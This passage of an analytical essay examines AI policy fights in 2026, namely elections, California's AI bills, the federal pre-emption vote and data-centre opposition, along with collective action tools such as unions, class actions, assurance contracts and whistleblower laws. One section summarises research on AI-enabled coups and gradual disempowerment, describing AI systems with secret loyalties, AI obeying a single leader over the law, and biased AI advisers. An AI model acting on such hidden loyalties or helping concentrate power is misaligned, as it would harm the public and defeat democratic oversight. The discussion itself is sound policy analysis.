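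These results do not show that AI decided the election. Democrats won their largest majority in Congress for half a century, helped by anger about prices and Trump. Many of them had attacked data centres, but they would probably have won many of the same races anyway. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans in its exit poll also opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of them still voted Republican. A fair test would compare Democrats who campaigned against data centres with Democrats in similar districts who hardly mentioned them.

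Many politicians probably now see the AI industry's support as a risk. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes a Republican lobbyist who thought her party's talk of beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

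But the industry can block most bills without majority support in Congress, because the Senate's rules let 41 of its 100 senators stop them. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes. Safety advocates have to persuade both chambers and the president, so their opponents can stop a bill by persuading any one of them to refuse it.

### California's two attempts

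State legislatures have been easier to persuade than Congress. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including Encode, which later helped organise the Pacing the Frontier letter. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

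Both houses passed the bill by large margins, and polls commissioned by its supporters found that most Californians favoured it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He argued that it judged models by their size instead of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

Wiener came back in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
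| Safety plan | Developers had to write one and be able to shut a model down | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Main penalty | The state could sue over serious harm, or an imminent threat of it | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
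| Result | Vetoed in September 2024 | Signed in September 2025 |

An industry campaign probably led Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. Most voters had never heard of the bill, so he had little to fear from them, while technology companies are among California's largest employers and taxpayers. His stated reasons may have been sincere, but the veto would have been much harder if the bill had been well known.

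The second result owed more to a persistent legislator and his allies, and to a split in the industry. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the other large developers opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047. An expert group Newsom appointed after the veto also recommended more transparency, which made it easier for him to sign. Public support may have helped keep the subject on the agenda, but legislators had removed the parts that would have cost companies most. Wiener is a good example of Wilson's policy entrepreneur, since voters have now elected him to Congress with Public First's help.

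Illinois revived the idea of audits with a law in 2026. Few voters would ask for an audit law by name, so pressure from the unorganized public probably doesn't explain it. More plausibly, advocates and legislators may have acted on the public's behalf, or developers that already let outsiders examine their models may have seen little to lose from a requirement that would burden their rivals more. Either explanation would produce the same law, so deciding between them requires evidence about who wrote it and who asked for changes.

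### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call this federal pre-emption, because national policy displaces state law. Supporters said companies could not work under fifty sets of rules. They also had a tactical reason to use a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

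The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected because her state has a law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She briefly agreed to a weaker five-year ban, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The margin of the vote makes the dispute look more one-sided than it was. Days earlier the ban had looked likely to survive, and even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once he had lost. The campaign against it included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians, but most voters were not following the issue.

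State officials were probably the most important opponents of the ban. They had their own powers to defend, staff to do the work and direct access to senators from their own parties, so they did not face the public's collective action problem. The music industry also had an interest in stopping the ban, so its defeat was partly a victory for a rival industry. The public mattered mainly because nobody could claim it wanted the ban.

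The industry's allies kept trying to pre-empt state AI laws. A Republican congressman introduced a temporary ban on such laws in September 2025, and in December party leaders dropped a plan to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. That month Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a president can issue one without the Senate's approval. Pre-emption was still one of the main disputes between the two networks at the November 2026 elections.

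Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports on a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress. In the poll, 61 per cent of Democrats said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to block state AI laws. That figure probably overstates the electoral risk, because people who have just answered questions about an issue tend to give it more weight than they will on election day. At least three-quarters of Democrats and independents, and 74 per cent of Republicans, agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy.

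The need for 60 Senate votes helps the industry block federal safety rules, but it also makes it harder to pass an ordinary bill that overrides state laws. As with sugar, whoever is defending an existing law has the advantage.

### A building in the neighbourhood

In May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, and 48 per cent of all Americans opposed it strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). By November, opposition was 76 per cent in NBC's exit poll. Majorities of about the same size want AI regulated, but people have acted far more often on their opposition to data centres.

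Suppose a proposed data centre would lower the value of 300 nearby homes by $10,000 each, and a legal challenge would cost $60,000. No household would pay for that alone, but any seven could split the bill and each still gain. In Olson's terms, the neighbours are an intermediate group. They can see who turns up to a public meeting, and everyone there learns how many others object. They also have leverage, because a company usually needs permission from a local board whose members live nearby and face them at the next election.

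In November, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, more than half of them in Ohio. They sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to a tally cited by Free Press Journal. NDTV Profit instead reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. The measures ranged from bans to limits on energy use, and some were only advisory. Residents mostly get such measures onto the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these results do not show that similar measures would win everywhere.

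Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Texas Governor Greg Abbott had once promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but during the campaign he announced that it would stop issuing new permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only". Hinojosa won and has promised a moratorium.

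Abbott's reversal is better evidence of public influence than his defeat, which had many causes. He changed his position before anyone had voted, presumably because he thought the old one would lose him votes. No rival industry seems to have been behind the local campaigns, and although national advocacy groups helped to spread the issue, residents did much of the campaigning. The case that ordinary people brought about the result is stronger here than in the other three disputes.

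Public opposition to data centres may have influenced where companies build more than how they develop AI. Analysts quoted by Free Press Journal thought that projects might move to other states, and that tighter oversight was more likely than broad bans. However, Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, so a moratorium there could slow the whole industry, at least for a while.

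### Who speaks for the public?

In three of the four disputes, organised groups claimed to act for a public that was mostly not paying attention. Critics of the safety movement say it is itself a small interest group with rich backers. Andreessen has called its messages "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money".

The criticism has some force. Public First spent more than Leading the Future in the midterms, and a single AI company provided half of the money it had raised. Strict rules could help Anthropic if they burden its competitors more, although it would have to obey them too. HR NEWS notes that the side calling for tougher rules has a transparency problem of its own. Olson's reasoning predicts this reliance on a large donor, because a latent group's cause usually gets a campaign only when someone with a large stake or strong convictions pays for it.

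Public First's claim to represent the public can be true even though it has a wealthy backer. Most Americans want more regulation, so Public First is closer to public opinion on that question than its rival. It is harder to say whether the public shares the movement's priorities. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Yet about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important to keep AI under human control. As with the exit polls, people can rate an issue as very important and still rank others above it.

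The article also argues that the AI safety movement excluded the public "by design". For years its members preferred long technical posts and private meetings with officials and executives, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build powerful AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestselling warning about the dangers of such AI, *Superintelligence* (2014), did help inspire the founding of OpenAI. But when activists held a rally against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026, only between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people turned up.

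Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the movement needs allies who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because arguments about extinction alone will never match the industry's money. Members of Congress will write AI laws with whichever groups show up. The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He thinks a popular movement could drop the most serious risks in favour of whichever issues attract supporters, and that a clumsy one could damage the expert credibility and vague public support for regulation that safety advocates already have.

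The November votes support part of each argument. Far more people voted against data centres than have ever marched against superintelligence, so McCoy is probably right about which issue draws more people. But a town's ban on data centres would not by itself make any company test its models more carefully.

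## How does AI itself change the balance?

Large groups have some protection even when they never organise, because leaders need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs staff. If a leader treats these people badly enough, some will leave, work slowly or refuse orders. If AI can do their work, the leader loses less when they do this.

Several works published in 2025 develop this argument, but they differ on what would go wrong.

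### What leaders need people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone planning it. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never had to live without it.

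A government that taxes skilled workers has a reason to build schools. It also has to keep its soldiers loyal, because they can overthrow it, stand aside while others do, or refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could weaken these limits on government power one at a time, and each step might look like an improvement, with lower crime and cheaper services.

Leaders might hand more decisions to AI even if they would all prefer to keep people involved. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and governments fear falling behind other countries in the same way. Each has reason to hand over a little more, which is itself a collective action problem.

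Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If workers lose their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Citizens would then depend for money on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about deliberate seizures of power. Anyone who wants to take over a government today needs many helpers, any of whom might refuse or warn others. The report describes three dangers: AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, systems with secret loyalties that outsiders cannot detect, and a small group with sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

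80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, makes some of the same points in its profile *Extreme power concentration*. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by persuading other forces not to intervene. Plotters who controlled an automated army would have fewer people to persuade. They would not have to wait for AI to replace most workers, so a coup could happen while nearly everyone still had a job.

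*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on why the powerful invest in other people. Educated citizens pay more tax, and engineers who get free meals and laundry are less likely to leave for a competitor. If AI earns the money instead, this spending no longer pays for itself. Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

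Drago and Laine's claim is the easiest to check as events unfold. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to rely on AI companies for a share of their revenue similar to oil's in these countries, they would see the curse taking hold.

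80,000 Hours thinks these dangers could make each other worse. Great wealth buys political influence, which makes it easier to seize power, and whoever holds power can make it harder for everyone else to see what is happening. In the extreme case, AI does all economic and military work, and "strikes and uprisings won't have any bite".

It is very uncertain when AI could do all human work. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for all human occupations until 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so neither date is very reliable. But a group can lose most of its leverage long before then.

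### Researchers who automate their own work

AI researchers may be among the first to see how AI changes the balance, because their employers are trying to automate AI research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

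The companies measured this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. They also have a commercial reason to appear to be progressing fast. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Even when OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in more than half the time.

The little outside evidence suggests similar limits. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

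Partial automation can increase the leverage of the people who remain. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who can each do one task a day, and a project consists of 100 tasks. The company has enough computing power for at most ten projects a day.

| Tasks per project done by AI | Projects finished a day | Projects lost if one researcher stays home | Projects lost if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
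| 50 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 95 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first, as AI takes over more tasks, each researcher's work supports more projects, so the company loses more when she is absent. In a company with 100 researchers, when AI does 90 of every 100 tasks, each researcher has ten times the leverage she started with, and together they can run ten projects instead of one. But if the company still has only ten projects when AI does 95 of the tasks, it needs only 50 researchers, and half the staff could strike without the company losing anything. When AI does 99, ten loyal researchers could keep every project going while the other 90 were on strike.

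Kulveit and colleagues show a similar pattern in a simplified model of the whole economy, where wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

Unlike the researchers in the example, real researchers are not interchangeable. A junior researcher who mostly writes code may lose leverage early, while a senior one who can tell which experiments are worth running may become harder to replace. The researchers with the most leverage would then be few enough to organise easily, but executives could also bargain with each of them separately.

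If leverage does rise and then collapse, a threat to stop work is most powerful shortly before the collapse. Staff who want to use it therefore have some reason not to wait. But they may not know how close the collapse is, and they cannot learn this from the published figures, which measure how much of the work Claude leads rather than how much could continue without staff.

Automation could also reduce the number of people who know what a company is doing. If a company needed only a dozen researchers, fewer people could warn others about its work.

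### Why small groups may benefit first

AI could also help people act together by finding others who agree with them, drafting proposals and negotiating terms. This would make coordination easier for everyone, but small groups might benefit sooner.

Suppose an agreement is worth *v* to each of *n* people, and each pair of them must settle terms at a cost of *c*. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the agreement is worth more than it costs only if

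*c* < 2*v*/(*n* − 1).

An agreement worth $1,000 to each person becomes profitable for five executives once the cost per pair falls below $500. For a thousand researchers, the cost per pair has to fall below about $2, and for 100 million citizens, below about two-thousandths of a cent.

Large groups can avoid most of this work by dealing through a single organiser or website instead of in pairs, so the work per member need not rise with the size of the group. But somebody has to set up the organisation and persuade people to trust it, which is itself a public good. A group of five executives doesn't need such an organisation because its members can meet and talk directly.

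Richer groups may also get more from the same technology. If AI gives better advice when it runs for longer or in more copies, a company with its own data centres will get better advice than a citizen with a monthly subscription. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models they have not released. If events move very fast, only the people with the best models and the most computing power might be able to keep up.

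AI companies may also have reasons to make coordination harder for everyone else. A company could keep its progress secret, or offer the public AI advisers that are biased towards its interests. People might have trouble detecting the bias, or proving that anyone intended it, because it could also arise by accident in training.

Staff at frontier developers are unusual because some of them can use the same unreleased models as their executives. But they use them on the company's computers, where the company could see them planning a strike.

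A head start matters most if a small group can use it to gain something lasting, such as a law or control of an institution. Otherwise large groups may catch up as the tools get cheaper. No one appears to have measured who gains first from AI that helps people coordinate, so this claim rests mostly on theory.

### Persuasion by machine

The evidence is better for persuasion, which is one way to gain influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and they first released the study in June 2026.

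In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, then rated it again. In the first experiment, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader added, compared with an unrelated chat, and how many more points the AI systems added.

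| Persuaders | Points added | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

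In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity added about 7 pence to the average donation, and AI added 21 pence.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

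The study shows that AI can persuade people in a conversation, but not that it can change the result of an election. The participants were paid to take part, whereas voters can ignore a campaign's messages. A campaign would first have to get people's attention, and then either reach them shortly before they vote or contact them repeatedly.

AI persuasion could weaken an advantage large groups have had. Popular causes can often find volunteers to knock on doors, which unpopular causes have to pay people to do. If software persuades as well as a good canvasser, a rich group with few supporters needs fewer people willing to canvass. This would matter under Esteban and Ray's model, in which large groups do best in contests where members give time and small groups do better when members give money.

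Hackenburg and colleagues think AI could shift the balance either way. Cheap AI could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. But even if everybody had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. In a dispute over AI regulation, those companies would supply persuasion to both sides while being a party themselves.

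### What people could still withhold

People have leverage as customers as well as workers, because companies need their spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. But most people get the money they spend by working, and about 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour. Mass unemployment would therefore weaken their leverage as customers too, unless they had another income.

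Employers have a reason to keep paying workers, who are also their customers, but they face a collective action problem of their own. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 workers who earn $50,000 each and spend 1 per cent of their wages on its products. It saves $50 million a year and loses $500,000 in sales, while other companies lose most of the workers' spending. Drago and Laine also expect companies to trade more with one another and with governments, and to rely less on ordinary consumers.

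Owning shares could replace some of the lost wages. A worker whose pension fund holds shares in AI companies would receive part of the profits. But many people own few shares or none, and small shareholders receive income but have little say in what the company does.

Votes and legal rights give people leverage that depends less on their work. Retired people have almost no labour to withhold, yet politicians in rich democracies are wary of cutting pensions because so many retired people vote. The residents who blocked data centres in 2026 had leverage because companies needed their permission to build. Automation could strengthen this kind of leverage for a while, since more AI requires more land and electricity.

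Votes and rights protect people only if officials count the votes and enforce court orders. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while the politicians who win them decide less, because they rely on AI systems to advise them and to draft and carry out laws.

Resource-rich countries provide some evidence of how governments behave when they do not need their citizens' taxes, and that behavior varies widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Neither was a democracy, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

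A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still look after them. According to Eibl and Hertog, whether it does depends on how threatened its rulers feel. Oman's sultan had a strong reason to win people over in the early 1970s because he was fighting a left-wing rebellion. But AI might weaken this protection, because an automated army might remove the threat of rebellion as well as the need for taxes.

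Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil in 1969, and voters made sure they shared in the wealth. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run the government, serve in the army and do most other work, so it cannot show whether democracy would last if the state no longer needed them for any of this.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Voters and staff who notice this happening might interrupt the advance while they still have leverage. The votes against data centres show that people will sometimes act early, though probably few of those voters were thinking about whether the government would still need them in twenty years.

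## What helps large groups act together?

Staff and voters who want to use their leverage before it fades have to act together. What would help them depends on whether they are leaving the work to others, afraid of acting alone, afraid of their employer, or unsure what to ask for.

### Unions with something to sell

Unions deal with free riding by offering members something that other workers can't get as easily. In Sweden, Denmark and Finland, unions run most of the funds that pay unemployment benefit. Workers can usually join a fund without joining the union, but many join both. More than half of employees in all three countries belong to a union, compared with about a tenth in the United States. When the Swedish government made the funds much more expensive in 2007, the share of employees in unions fell from 77 to 71 per cent within about two years. Insurance can't fully explain high membership,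 though, since about half of Norwegian employees belong to unions that don't provide it.

A union for AI staff could offer help with visas, a lawyer to read exit agreements, or a fund for people who resign over safety. A researcher might join only for the visa help, and her dues would still help pay an organiser. But members who join for such benefits may not strike when asked. They also have little reason to watch the union's officials, and Michels thought this kind of inattention lets leaders come to rule their members.

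### Lawyers who organise for a fee

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. In an American class action for money, people who fit the court's definition belong to the class unless they opt out, so someone who does nothing counts as taking part. The lawyers usually pay the costs and take their fee from the award. This gives them a large stake, which no single member has, and they organise people who would never have sued alone.

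Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, brought such a case against Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded about 7 million copies of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion before a trial could decide what it owed, and another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

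The table compares the settlement with what a court could have awarded. The number of eligible works, 482,460, comes from Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* (2025), the legal limits from the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), and the lawyers' fees from The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

| | Per work | All eligible works |
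|---|---|---|
| Least a court could award | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Most a court could award for wilful copying | $150,000 | $72 billion |
| Lawyers' fees, out of the settlement | $209 | $101 million |

Few authors would fight a technology company for years over $3,109. Courts rarely award maximum damages, especially when a case covers so many works, but Anthropic could not count on a lower award. Authors and publishers who thought they could do better opted out, and some have sued separately.

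By July 2026 authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books in the Anthropic settlement, according to the Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). In the typical consumer settlement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied in 2019, only 9 per cent of the people who received a notice filed a claim. A payment of $3,000 was worth the trouble of filling in a form, and writers already had an organisation to remind them. The Authors Guild also created a selective incentive by offering its members help with the claim and inviting other writers to join to get it.

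Members of a class can win together and still disagree over how to divide the money. Most authors will not keep the whole sum. An author with a trade publisher gets half by default, or about $1,500. The first payments went out in late November and covered about 70 per cent of each award, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports that the novelist Courtney Milan put this at roughly $2,200 per work. Textbook contracts have no default split, and Vigdor, in *Authors wrangle with publishers over $1.9 billion Anthropic AI settlement*, describes writers who accused their publishers of trying to take money that belonged to the writers.

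The settlement left out most of the books that Anthropic copied. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* reports that of the 7 million files, roughly 3 million were duplicates and 2.5 million were works in languages other than English. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Publishers often handle registration, so an author whose publisher forgot got nothing. The Authors Guild notes that one publisher, Macmillan, offered to make up the loss to its own authors. Translators who had worked for a flat fee and most people with a story in an anthology also got nothing. The class consisted of people with a strong legal claim, a much smaller group than the people with a grievance.

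Clients in a class action hardly monitor the lawyers who act for them, because an author who loses $200 to an excessive fee won't spend a week contesting it, so the judge has to monitor them instead. In this case the lawyers asked for $187.5 million and the judge awarded them just over $101 million. Berg (2026), in *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, reports that two law firms she left out of the award have appealed.

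Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement covers only past piracy. A company that buys a copy of each book can still rely on Alsup's ruling about training, though other authors can challenge it in their own cases. The sum is small for Anthropic, which has since raised about $93.5 billion by selling shares to the public.

Class actions are less useful to people worried about a future AI disaster. They work best when a harm has already happened and the law sets damages for it. Fear of a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but not about an accident so large that the company could never pay the damages.

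### Bargaining over information

Writers could negotiate before a company uses their work. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others pool their information in organisations that bargain on their behalf. These organisations could ask for payment, limits on how companies use the information, or regular reports on what they do with it.

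Vincent and colleagues argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and the people who produce it earn much less than it is worth to society. In their view, AI worsens this by making published information easier to exploit, and most of the benefit goes to whoever has the capital to act on it. They fear that people will then produce less new information or keep it secret, while power becomes concentrated in a few companies.

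Suppose an AI company would pay up to $50 million for the archives of 1,000 local newspapers, but would lose almost nothing if one were missing. It can offer each paper $5,000 and ignore any that refuse. If all 1,000 negotiate together and can keep the company from getting their archives without a deal, they could ask for as much as $50,000 each. The company would then have a reason to offer a few of them a better deal to leave the group.

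Competition law is a serious obstacle to collective action. American law lets employees bargain together through a union, but it treats newspapers and freelance writers as businesses, and businesses that agree on a common price may be guilty of price-fixing. Vincent and colleagues think this risk may discourage producers from organising. They want the FTC and the Justice Department to issue guidance or a "safe harbor", a rule that treats organisations as acting lawfully if they meet certain conditions.

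The American songwriters' society ASCAP sells licences for its members' songs collectively, under a 1941 antitrust agreement with the government that lets a court settle disputes about fees. Australia passed a law in 2021 to make Google and Meta bargain with news publishers and to let the publishers negotiate together. Both companies signed deals with publishers, including joint deals with small rural papers. But in 2024 Meta said it would not renew its agreements. Because Meta could do without news, the publishers had less leverage than the law seemed to give them.

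Authors will have the same problem if Alsup's view of fair use prevails, because they can't withhold a book that anyone may buy and train on. Bargaining should work better for unpublished archives, medical records and other information that a company can't get elsewhere. Bargaining could also hurt outsiders. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that organised workers can become a harmful cartel, and the largest AI companies could pay high fees more easily than their smaller rivals.

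### Pledges that bind only if others join

An assurance contract can help people who are willing to contribute but afraid of being alone. It is a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people make it too. Many crowdfunding websites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target, so nobody risks paying for a project that falls short. But people who expect a project to fall short still have no reason to pledge, so it will fail if everyone expects it to.

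In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a fix called the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if too few people pledge. Suppose ten people would each gain $150 from a public good that costs $1,000. The organiser asks each of them to pledge $100, needs all ten pledges, and promises every pledger $5 if the total falls short. The table shows the outcomes for Ana, one of the ten.

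| What the other nine do | Ana pledges | Ana doesn't pledge |
|---|---|---|
| All nine pledge | $50 | $0 |
| At least one doesn't | $5 | $0 |

Ana does better by pledging, no matter what she expects the others to do. Since the same is true of everyone, all ten pledge, they get the good, and the organiser never pays a bonus. Without the bonus, Ana would get nothing in the second row whether or not she pledged.

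The contract is much weaker when the project can succeed without everyone. Suppose the good costs $800 and the organiser needs only eight pledges.

| How many of the other nine pledge | Ana pledges | Ana doesn't pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Eight or nine | $50 | $150 |
| Seven | $50 | $0 |
| Six or fewer | $5 | $0 |

If eight others pledge, Ana can enjoy the good for free, so pledging is no longer always better. The bonus still helps, because everyone would rather have pledged if the project fails. The ten could settle on eight people paying and two not, but each would like to be one of the two. If they can't talk and all reason alike, the only equilibrium is for each to pledge with about 67 per cent probability, which gives the project only about a 31 per cent chance of success.

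An organiser could avoid this by requiring everybody to pledge, but that won't work for a large group. In a country of 100 million people, somebody will be ill, opposed or unaware of the idea. Dominant assurance contracts therefore work best for small groups, or for projects that need a fixed set of people. The organiser also needs money to back the promised bonus. Paying $5 to each of 100,000 disappointed pledgers would cost $500,000.

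Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested refund bonuses in laboratory crowdfunding experiments (*Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, 2021). Bonuses could raise the rate of success by half or more. Offering them only to people who contributed early worked about as well as offering them to everyone, and cost less. These results show that bonuses can work even when a project doesn't need every contributor. But the participants were giving money to a project with a known value, and they didn't risk losing their jobs.

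Campaigners on AI have tried conditional pledges without bonuses. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025, asked readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people did the same. That September, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He wanted its head, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies stopped too. A company would risk little by making such a promise, since it binds nobody until every rival has joined, but it would still show whether executives who blame their rivals for the race mean what they say.

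Signing a pledge can be dangerous for AI staff if their employer sees it. An organiser could keep the names sealed until enough people have signed, so that nobody is exposed alone. Callisto, an American non-profit, applies this idea to reports of sexual assault. A survivor records who attacked her, and the service acts only if somebody else names the same person. Researchers could similarly lodge a statement that becomes public once 500 colleagues have lodged it too, though they would have to trust whoever holds the list.

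A strike ballot is an older method that works like a pledge, because workers learn how many colleagues are willing to strike before anyone stops work. But neither a ballot nor a pledge can make people stop work on the day. A crowdfunding site can enforce a pledge by charging the pledger's card, but nobody has a similar way to hold researchers to a promise to stop work.

### Protection for people who speak up

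Some staff need protection from their employer more than they need colleagues to join them. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but building a dangerous AI model is often legal, so these laws may not cover staff who report it. Lawmakers have started to extend protection to such cases.

| | California's SB 53 | EU law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
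| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | A bill in the US Congress, introduced in May 2025 |
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of serious incidents | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangers to public safety, public health or national security, security flaws, and breaches of federal law |
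| Where they can report it | State or federal authorities, or inside the company | Inside the company or to the authorities, and publicly in some circumstances | Federal authorities, Congress, or inside the company |

California's law protects employees who report a danger even if it breaks no other rule, and companies can't use contracts to forbid these reports. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But this protection covers only people whose job includes assessing or managing these risks. An engineer whose job is only to train models, and who notices something alarming, has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

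European law protects more people but covers fewer subjects. A worker who thinks a model is dangerous is protected only if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the company has also broken the AI Act. She can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent.

The American bill is the broadest of these. It would let a worker who suffers retaliation seek her job back and twice her lost pay, and no employment contract could waive those rights. Senators from both parties sponsored it. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

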